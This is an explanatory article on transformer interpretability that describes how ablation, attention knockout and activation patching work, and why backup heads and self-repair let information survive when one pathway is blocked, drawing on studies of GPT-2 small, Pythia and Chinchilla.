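# Why blocking one information pathway in a transformer rarely removes the information from its outputs

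## How information moves through a transformer and what it means to block it

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text and scores every word or word fragment that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how such networks arrive at their outputs, often switch off part of a transformer and compare the output before and after. A large change shows that the part mattered, but a part often matters even when the output hardly changes. For example, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, contains three components that copy the correct name into the answer on a simple test. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for that name by only about 11 percent, because backup components make up most of the loss.

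### From tokens to logits

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token's position to which every later part of the network adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it. In Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

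Each layer makes two additions. For one token position, with x(l) for the residual stream after layer l:

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a(l) is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and m(l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. The MLP can transform what is already at a position, but only attention heads can bring in information from other positions.

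A head computes three short vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the reading position's query by the key of each position it could read from, which gives one score per position. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, passes the average through an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the reading position. Queries and keys therefore determine where a position reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies.

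In models that generate text, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. An attention edge is the link through which one position reads from an earlier one in a given layer and head. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, a 14-token sentence has 91 edges per head and about 13,000 in all.

The last position is the only one with access to the whole input, and the model makes its prediction there. It rescales the final residual stream to a standard size (normalization) and multiplies it by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The absolute size of a logit means little, so experimenters often report a logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small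 unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody, whom the model has to name. The logit difference in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". The model's average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name over the wrong one.

### Why there are so many routes

Under the update rule, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and whatever was there before carries on unchanged. Elhage and colleagues write that information persists "unless another layer actively deletes it". They saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do delete information, by reading a signal and adding its negative.

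Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, had worked out the consequence a year before the first transformer, for image classifiers with the same additive structure. Take two blocks, f1 and f2, and an input y0. The output is

y2 = y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0))

A signal can skip both blocks, pass through f1 only, pass through f2 only, or pass through f1 and then f2. That makes four paths. Three blocks make eight, and n blocks make 2^n. Deleting one block leaves half of the paths intact. In an older kind of network without the additions, the output is f2(f1(y0)), so there is only one path and deleting either block damages it.

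Veit and colleagues tested this on a standard set of small images. Deleting any single layer from VGG, an older kind of network, reduced its accuracy to chance. They then deleted single blocks from a residual network with 54 of them, and most deletions made no noticeable difference. Even when they deleted ten blocks at once, which leaves about a thousandth of the original paths, the error rate was only around 0.2.

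By the same count, GPT-2 small, with 24 additions per position, has almost 17 million paths from the bottom of the stream to the top, without counting heads separately or including movement between positions. The count does not measure how much each path carries. Nor are the paths independent, because f2 receives the sum of y0 and f1(y0), and a nonlinear block's response to a sum is not the sum of its responses. The count does establish that no single block in the middle of such a network lies on every path. Whether the remaining paths carry the same information as the deleted ones varies from case to case and has to be tested.

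### Ways of switching something off

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative, commonly in one of three ways. Zero ablation uses zeros. This is simple, but Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant, so zeroing it disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the information under study. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average preserved the fact that a head was supplying a name but not which name. Resample ablation uses the component's output on some other input.

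The three replacements can remove very different amounts of signal, so an experimenter who reports only "we ablated the component" leaves the amount unclear. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place the replacements on one scale, where +1 is the component's normal value on an input, −1 is its value on a matched input with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. In an invented example, a component has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false twin, so the midpoint is 3. Zero ablation then puts the component at −3 on the scale, far beyond the −1 that the false statement produces. If the component's average over the whole dataset is 3.5, mean ablation puts it at +0.5, which leaves half of the signal in place.

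Attention knockout is more selective because it blocks edges rather than whole components. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the scores of chosen edges to minus infinity before the softmax in every head of a layer, so the corresponding weights become exactly zero. The remaining weights still sum to one, so the reading position takes more from the other positions. Blocking an edge in one layer leaves the same link open in the next, so experimenters usually block a window of neighbouring layers. Knockout shows where information travels but not where it is stored.

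Activation patching copies an internal activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart and checks how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Features that the two prompts share, such as the language and the fact that the answer is a location, stay the same.

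Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the answer, while copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. A refinement called path patching sends the copied activation to only one chosen later component, while all the others receive the original. This can show whether one component affects another directly or through other components.

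### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Because the final residual stream is a sum, the logit of an answer is nearly a sum too. If we hold the final normalization fixed, the amount each component's own output contributes to the logit is its direct effect. An ablation measures the component's total effect, which is the change in the logit when the experimenter alters the component and lets everything after it respond.

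Before anyone compared the two systematically, it was natural to expect the total effect to be at least as large. Removing a component takes away its own contribution, and it should also harm any later component that depended on it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, held that expectation and found the reverse on most prompts and in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the discrepancy with a simple formula:

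self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the component's direct effect

In a toy example, head A adds 3 to the answer's logit, and a later head B adds max(0, 2.5 − a), where a is the amount head A added. Head B adds nothing while head A is present, but adds 2.5 when head A is removed.

| Heads removed | A adds | B adds | Answer's logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | – |
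| A | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Head A has a direct effect of 3, but ablating it causes a drop of only 0.5, because self-repair makes up the other 2.5 (−0.5 − (−3) = 2.5). Someone who ablated the heads one at a time would rank A as minor and B as irrelevant, and would be unable to explain why removing both destroys the answer.

Measurements on real models show the same pattern. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) took ten heads that retrieve a name in Pythia-410M, a small open language model, and stored their weights at a deliberately crude 4-bit precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the network made up about two thirds of the loss. This share varies, even within one model family. After an ablation that removed half a logit of direct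 contribution, the output of Pythia-410M ended slightly above its original level, while in Pythia-12B, a larger model trained on the same data, about three quarters of the loss remained.

The word "repair" can mislead because it suggests that a later component starts compensating after the ablation. Suppose we replace head B in the toy example with a head C that always subtracts five sixths of whatever A adds. In the intact model, A adds 3 and C subtracts 2.5, so the logit is 0.5. If we remove A, C has nothing to subtract from and the logit is 0. The direct effect is again 3, the loss is again 0.5 and the formula again gives 2.5, although no other component has started doing what A did. Ahmad and colleagues call a component like C a counterweight and argue that much of what researchers have recorded as self-repair is of this kind. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at what the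 later component was doing before the ablation, because the formula gives the same result for both.

Normalization can produce self-repair without any later head or MLP layer. It divides the final stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and end up larger. Suppose the answer's logit is 10 and the ablated head supplied 0.5 of it. If the smaller divisor enlarges the remaining 9.5 by 2 percent, it becomes 9.69, and the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. This enlargement occurred on 91 percent of those tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. The amount of self-repair an experimenter finds therefore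 depends partly on the replacement value.

### Three ways for information to survive a block

Measuring self-repair does not show how the information got through. For example, a model should continue the prompt "Paul moved to Lyon, in France, and once there he had to learn" with "French". An experimenter might want to stop the word "Lyon" from influencing that answer.

After an experimenter ablates a head that carries information about Lyon to the last position, the information may still arrive through another head. That head may already have been carrying it, or may retrieve it from the same place once the first head is gone. The experimenter can test for this by ablating both heads at once and checking whether the loss exceeds the sum of the losses from ablating each alone, as it does in the table above.

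The information may also take a detour through other positions. Suppose the experimenter blocks every edge from the last position to "Lyon", in all layers and heads. The last position can still read from "there", which comes after "Lyon" and may have read from it in an early layer. A position that takes in information and passes it on in this way is a relay position. To expose a detour, the experimenter has to block the edges into or out of the suspected relays, or use path patching. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a test that separates direct from indirect routes. Replacing the output of a model's first block lowered a later head's attention to a particular token from 0.93 to 0.68 in a model with 160 million parameters, and from 0.53 to 0.28 in one with a billion. When the experimenters isolated the direct route from the first block to that head, it carried approximately none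 of the dependence. Some intermediate computation must have passed the information on, but the test does not identify which one, or whether it involved other positions.

Finally, the model can recompute the information from the remaining evidence. Even if nothing about "Lyon" leaves its position, the prompt still contains "France", which is enough to arrive at "French", so blocking around "Lyon" cannot prevent this. One way to test for recomputation is to remove "in France" and see whether the answer now fails. Another is to interfere with the parts of the model that might do the reconstruction. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which investigates how language models recover from corrupted inputs, describes an experiment that forces four, six or all eight heads of a layer to spread their attention evenly over all available positions. Information still flows through those heads, but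 they can no longer give more weight to the useful words.

The three can occur together, and in a large model they probably often do, but they call for different remedies. Ablating more heads to find a second copy will not help much if the model is inferring the answer from a word still in the input.

### Unchanged output, decodable information and information in use

Reports of ablation experiments tend to conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that the output did not change, that the information can still be decoded inside the model, and that the model still uses it.

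An unchanged output is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. *MURANO* (2026) repeats the removal of GPT-2 small's three name-copying heads with mean ablation and finds that the logit difference rises slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. This result doesn't show that the heads are necessary, but the intact model may still use them.

Researchers test whether information can be decoded from a model's internal activations by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from those activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form a simple classifier can extract, but the model's later layers may not extract it.

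In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) measured all three in a single network, Laya, a transformer with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Laya generates no text, and its positions can read in both directions. Each option has a marker token followed by a name and a description, and Laya computes the option's score at the marker. To test whether the choice depended on the name or the description, the researchers moved each name onto another option's description. A version of Laya they had trained further on their own questions then chose the option with the right name and the wrong description on 67 percent of a 320-question sample.

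A probe could decode the name at the marker from the first layer onwards, but the edges from markers to names that drove the choice were in the middle of the network. Blocking them in layers 14 to 17 of 28 cut the rate from 67 to 16 percent. The same block left accuracy at 90 percent on the ordinary questions, where name and description agree. The model relied heavily on these edges but could fall back on the description for ordinary questions, so testing only those questions would have wrongly suggested that the edges do nothing.

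Khan and colleagues also trained a version on questions with scrambled names, to teach it to follow the descriptions, and it chose by name on only 11 percent of the sample. When they blocked the edges from markers to descriptions in versions trained this way, the rate rose to between 56 and 58 percent. Despite the low rate before blocking, these versions were still using the names, but the descriptions had outweighed them.

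## Removing the heads that copy a name in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across the best-known backup heads while studying how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". She is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so the task is called indirect object identification. Each test sentence contains two names, one of which appears twice, and the right answer is the name that appears once. The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. Over 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time.

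### The circuit

One can solve the task by listing the names so far, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit, or set of components, made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that does roughly this. To find it, they worked backwards from the output with path patching. They replaced each head's output in turn with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, let the change reach only the logits, and noted which replacements lowered the logit difference most. They then used the same method to find the heads that influence those heads, and so on towards the input.

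The model runs the steps in the opposite order. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and add the information that the name has occurred before, and where. Other heads reach the same result in two stages. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". Induction heads at the second "John" then use that information to attend to "went".

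At the last position of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here John) read this signal from the second "John". They pass it into the queries of later heads, so those heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then head) also act at the last position. They copy the names they attend to into the answer, and they now attend mostly to "Mary".

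Separate tests support the last two steps. When Wang and colleagues passed names directly through each name mover's value and output matrices, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They also replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs that pointed to the wrong name in the wrong place. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Reversing only the place lowered the difference to −0.99, and reversing only the name lowered it to 1.77. The S-inhibition heads therefore convey mainly the position of the repeated name, and to a lesser extent which name it is.

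Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the right name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

*MURANO* reports a reproduction in which the same three name movers had the strongest positive effects and the same two heads had the strongest negative effects. The preceding step, S-inhibition, reproduced less well. Corrupting the S-inhibition signal in the queries of heads 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, as expected, but corrupting it in the queries of head 9.6 raised the difference slightly.

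### Removing the name movers

Every role in the circuit has several heads, so Wang and colleagues worried that they had missed some. To check, they mean-ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, though the model should have failed if only these heads wrote the answer.

After removing the name movers, the researchers searched again for heads with a direct effect on the logits and found that a different set now had the largest effects. They kept the eight that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2 percent, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first mention of the repeated name, and one attends to its second mention. The researchers guessed that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that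 switches off random parts of a network at each step and so should favour networks with spare components, but they did not test this.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how the effect of each backup changes when the name movers are absent. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences and replaced a head's output with its output on the version with unrelated names. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so they are perhaps better described as weaker name movers that are always active. Without the name movers, the effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. These are total effects, whereas Wang and colleagues selected the backups by direct effect, so the two results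 can both be right. But the eight heads were labeled backups because of how they ranked after one particular ablation, and only some of them behave like heads that are inactive until the name movers are removed.

In the same experiment, the measured importance of a name mover depended heavily on the direction of the test. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues copied head 9.9's clean output into a run on the corrupted sentence, the logit difference rose by 2.58. Copying its corrupted output into a clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29. Head 9.9 can produce much of the preference for the right name by itself, but the model can do almost as well without it.

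Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares backup heads to a standard philosophical example of preemption. Suzy throws a rock that shatters a bottle, and Billy's rock arrives a moment later. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but the bottle would have broken without it. Mueller argues that ablating components one at a time will not reveal backup heads, because, like Billy's throw, they make a difference only when the primary cause is removed. In GPT-2 small, this method barely reveals the name movers either. Wang and colleagues found them by measuring direct effects.

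A circuit can reproduce the model's normal output without including its backup heads. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit with no backups and no negative name movers, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, completeness, under which the circuit and the model must still agree after the same heads are removed from both. The simpler circuit fails this test when the name movers are removed, because it has no heads to replace them. Their 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart, which is 87 percent of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore still lacks some of the model's routes to the answer.

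### Removing the backups as well

If the backups make up for the lost name movers, removing both groups should do much more harm than removing either alone. Gong and colleagues tested this by zero-ablating the heads on sentences from one template. The intact model's logit difference on these sentences was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Separate losses added up | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
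| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. For a random set of the same size, the joint effect roughly equaled the sum. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) reports the same pattern from independent measurements. On one template, the damage was 0.46 from removing the name movers, 0.35 from removing the backups, and 1.87 from removing both, compared with a sum of 0.81. The excess persisted across eight variations in wording and name order, under both mean and zero ablation.

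Even so, the eight backups are only part of the explanation. With all 11 heads gone, about half of the logit difference in the experiment by Gong and colleagues was still there. They also added up the direct contributions of each group of heads before and after removing the name movers:

| Group | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
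| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as backups gained 1.11, and the remaining heads gained slightly more, 1.16. Together, these gains almost cancel the 2.52 that was lost.

Some of the second gain must come from the negative name movers, which have less to oppose once the name movers stop writing "Mary". In Erramilli's measurements, removing the two negative heads from the intact model raised the logit difference by 2.27. Removing them together with the name movers raised it by only 0.14, although the effects of removing each group separately add up to a rise of 1.97. This gap of 1.83 is larger than the gap of about 1.1 for the name movers and their backups. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains the behavior of the two groups by opposite changes in attention, reporting that without the name movers, the negative heads attend less to the right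 name and the backups attend more. Ahmad and colleagues go further and classify as counterweights all seven heads in this circuit that fit their model.

The dependence extends beyond the named groups. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the circuit's 26 heads, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads push the model towards the right name when the circuit is intact and towards the wrong one when it is ablated.

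### Finding backups by how much their effect grows

Wang and colleagues found the backups by hand, on a task they already understood. Gong and colleagues wanted a procedure that would find them without knowing the right answer to each sentence. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of primary heads that the analyst has already identified. It gives every other head h the score

score(h) = size of h's effect with the primary heads removed − size of h's effect with them present

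Ablating the head can change the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The size of the effect is the variance of these changes, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model and averaged over the test sentences. The weighting makes a change in a likely token count for more than the same change in an unlikely one. A change that raises all logits equally counts as zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

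The subtraction is there because a dormant backup and an irrelevant head can look identical in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Suppose that the strength of the answer is

q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 if the primary heads are present and 0 if they are not, and b is the activation of a backup, normally 1. While q is 1, the second term vanishes and the answer's strength is 1 whatever b does. Ablating the backup changes nothing. Its gradient, which measures how the output responds to a very small change in b, is also zero. A head that does not appear in the formula at all gives exactly the same readings. Once the primary heads are gone, q is 0 and the answer's strength equals b, so ablating the backup now destroys the answer while ablating the irrelevant head still does nothing. No score that uses only a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect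 in the intact model can tell these two heads apart.

Real backups are not perfectly dormant, so how much this matters in practice has to be measured. Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the name movers and checked where the eight known backups fell in the ranking. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. Random guessing would score 0.5.

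| What the ranking uses | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in the best gradient-based score | 0.938 |

The last two rows are almost equal, so the improvement comes from comparing the model with and without its name movers, and the choice of effect measure matters little. Looking only at the model without its name movers works less well because it also picks out the many heads that matter in both states, which the subtraction removes.

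Despite its ROC-AUC of 0.941, the ranking doesn't reliably separate the known backup heads from the others. Only four of the top eight heads are known backups, and an analyst would have to check about the top twenty to find six.

The intact model also contains more clues to which heads are backups than one might expect from the proof. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers, and reached 0.93 without removing anything. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name from the last position gave 0.96, but this requires knowing in advance what a name mover does. Neither result contradicts the proof, which concerns heads whose readings are identical, because the real backups visibly attend to the right name.

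The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by removing the three name movers, which favors any score computed by removing the same three heads. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing any primary heads. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and can copy names but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five are also on the original list. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on the new list, compared with 0.444 for ordinary ablation.

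### Testing whether the match is specific

The ranking from conditional co-ablation depends on which heads are missing, and removing other heads that disturb the model about as much does not reproduce it. Gong and colleagues tested this by drawing 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the network. Conditional co-ablation with these sets in place of the name movers identified the eight backup heads with a ROC-AUC of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

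Normalization could also have explained the backups' growth, because it can enlarge the remaining contributions after an ablation. When the researchers fixed the normalization factors at their original values, the known backups kept about 80 percent of their growth and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983.

Gong and colleagues also ran a freezing test, because a head can become more important without being the reason the model still favors the right name. They removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so the backups made their usual contribution but could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, from 2.29 to about 1.72. This is good evidence that the backups' response, not just their usual contribution, helps preserve the answer. The drop is smaller than the 1.11 by which their direct contribution had grown, presumably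 because later heads respond to the freezing too.

Freezing the eight heads with the highest conditional co-ablation scores caused a loss of 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for random sets, whose results varied widely. But the size of the loss doesn't reliably show whether a set of heads consists of backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by the best gradient-based score caused a loss of 1.36, though none of them is a known backup.

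The backups also respond gradually. Ablating a backup caused an average drop of 0.046 with all the name movers in place, and drops of 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 after the researchers removed one, two and then all three name movers. The drop grew at a similarly steady rate when they scaled the name movers down in steps without removing them entirely. These results provide no evidence of a mechanism that detects a failure and turns the backups on.

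The method can also identify some of the heads missing from a circuit. Gong and colleagues started with a circuit that had no backup heads and compared how much removing the name movers reduced its performance and the full model's. The two drops differed by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the circuit reduced this gap to 0.24, slightly better than the 0.30 for the circuit Wang and colleagues had described. Adding random heads resulted in a gap of 0.50.

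### How far the result extends

Gong and colleagues also applied the method to eight other models, with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They replaced the name task with a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again, and measured how well each model predicted the second copy. Much of this ability comes from induction heads, so they treated the four strongest as the primary set. They removed those four, then also removed the ten heads that scored highest on conditional co-ablation.

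In all eight models this did more damage than removing ten random heads, from 1.9 times as much in the smallest Pythia model to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B. Random heads are a weak baseline, though. Heads chosen by their ordinary ablation effect in the intact model did more damage than the conditionally chosen heads in three of the eight models, and heads chosen by the best gradient-based score did slightly more damage when averaged over model families. These experiments show that the method finds heads that matter after the induction heads are gone. They do not show that the conditional comparison is needed to find those heads, or that the heads are backups, since nobody has an independent list of backups for these models.

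A check within GPT-2 small gave a similarly modest result. The researchers removed four different groups of primary heads, each on three kinds of prompt, and compared every remaining head's score with the loss caused by freezing that head. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so the score is a poor predictor of how much an individual head contributes to the recovery.

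The detailed evidence on backups comes from one model with 124 million parameters, tested on short template sentences with a single name as the right answer. The evidence is fairly robust within that setting. Two other sentence templates gave ROC-AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92, and three other replacement values gave ROC-AUCs between 0.96 and 0.97.

The more serious practical limit is that the analyst has to supply the primary heads. The set can be incomplete, since one name mover alone still gave 0.94, but including unrelated heads does more harm. Adding four of them to the three name movers lowered the figure to 0.74. For a behaviour that nobody has studied, the analyst must first find at least one primary head, and ordinary ablation may miss it because its backups compensate when it is removed.

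## Removing whole attention layers and single heads on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues found compensation similar to that of GPT-2 small's backup heads in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model more than fifty times as large. They tested it on factual prompts, so this kind of compensation isn't limited to one small model or one artificial task. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

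### Ablating an attention layer

The researchers used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation and stops before the answer. For example, the model has to name the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally, which is baseball. For each prompt, the researchers looked at the token that the intact model ranked highest.

They measured the direct and total effects of each of the 32 attention layers at the last position. For the total effect, they used resample ablation with 15 alternative prompts, because results varied widely from one replacement to another. On average, the replacements brought each layer's own contribution close to zero.

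McGrath and colleagues had expected the total effect to match or exceed the direct effect. If a layer adds 2 to the answer's logit and a later layer uses its output to add another 1, ablating the first layer should lower the logit by 3. For most prompts and layers, however, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect, so later parts of the network must have changed in a way that raised it.

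The researchers recalculated every layer's direct effect after each ablation. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then added substantially more to the answer's logit than it had in the intact model, while the contributions of the other later attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit, lowered it less.

McGrath and colleagues describe such examples as largely anecdotal, so they repeated the procedure for every layer and every prompt. For each ablation they calculated

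compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

They then fitted a straight line relating this compensation to the direct effect of the ablated layer. The slope is the share of the loss that later layers make up. If the slope is 0.7 and the removed layer had added 2 logits, later layers restore 1.4, leaving a loss of 0.6. The slope was below 1 at every layer past layer 13, so the repair was incomplete. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

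The relationship was tightest at layer 23, where it explained 92 percent of the variance. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was from prompt to prompt, not how much of the loss it restored. Almost all of the compensation at layer 23 came from MLP layers that lowered the answer's logit less than they did before the ablation. Attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network. The idea that other attention layers take over for the ablated one therefore fits layer 18 better than layer 23.

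This relationship did not hold in the first or last layers. Ablating early layers did a lot of damage, although they contribute almost nothing directly to the answer. The last layers have few layers after them that could respond to the ablation.

The answer's logit partly recovers in the experiment, but this does not show that layer 20 supplies everything layer 18 had supplied. Layer 18 may also have written information that later layers use for other purposes. McGrath and colleagues note that testing this would require ablating several layers together.

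### Ablating single heads

Factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, and removing a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of the Pile, the model's training data. For each token, they compared the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with how much that logit fell after resample ablation.

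For many of the heads, including heads in the last layer, ablation lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect, averaged over the million tokens. In Pythia-1B, the attention heads and MLP of each layer run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after the last layer's heads, and it must have produced the compensation there.

A head typically makes a large contribution on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda also looked at the 2 percent of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Across models of several sizes and families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair varied in size from head to head and was usually incomplete.

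The compensation also differed greatly from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens. For heads 20.6 and 22.11, later changes in the model made up for part of the lost contribution on average, but the results for single tokens were widely scattered around that average. The compensation was sometimes negligible and sometimes larger than the head's original contribution, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. Head 20.14 makes sizeable contributions, but their size had no clear relation to the loss from removing the head. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later changes may cancel nearly all of this head's direct effect.

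The researchers had thought that removing single heads might give cleaner results than removing whole layers, but it did not. They reject any simple rule such as "late heads are repaired by 70 percent". McGrath and colleagues found a more regular pattern in the middle layers of their model, perhaps because they used one type of prompt and several replacements for each prompt. Small contributions also make the percentages unstable. If a head adds 0.05 to a logit and its removal happens to raise later contributions by 0.10, the formula gives a repair of 200 percent.

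Together, the two studies show that compensation is common in later layers and is not confined to name-copying or factual recall. They do not provide a correction factor for ablation results, because average compensation is a poor predictor of compensation for a particular head on a particular token.

### Whether dropout is the cause

Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout causes backup heads. The results from Chinchilla rule this out as a general explanation, because DeepMind trained that model without dropout or related methods that skip whole layers. Dropout could still add to the redundancy of models trained with it.

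The Hydra effect is puzzling in models trained without dropout, because models aren't ablated in ordinary use and protection against ablation seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that the protection helps during training. If an update occasionally breaks a component, a network would lose less performance if another component could do the same work. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that they have not tested it.

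Some attention heads lose their functions during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 had been the main successor head, meaning it raised the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as the behaviour grew stronger in head 11.0. The model's performance on the tasks that depend on these heads stayed roughly stable.

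Tigges and colleagues consider it plausible that self-repair helped keep performance stable, but they did not test this. Head 11.0 may instead have improved first and made head 5.9 unnecessary. More importantly, the natural dropout conjecture also requires that such losses cause training to favour networks with spare components, and the checkpoints contain no evidence on whether they do.

Some compensation may occur even if training never rewarded robustness to damage. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce, and that part of the measured repair is a side effect of normalization. Ahmad and colleagues attribute other cases to counterweights.

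### Layers as repeated corrections of one guess

Rushing and Nanda discuss a more developed but speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional guess at the next token, and many layers make updates that tend to reduce its error. The contrasting view is that each layer carries out its own step of a longer procedure, as the groups of heads do in the name-copying circuit.

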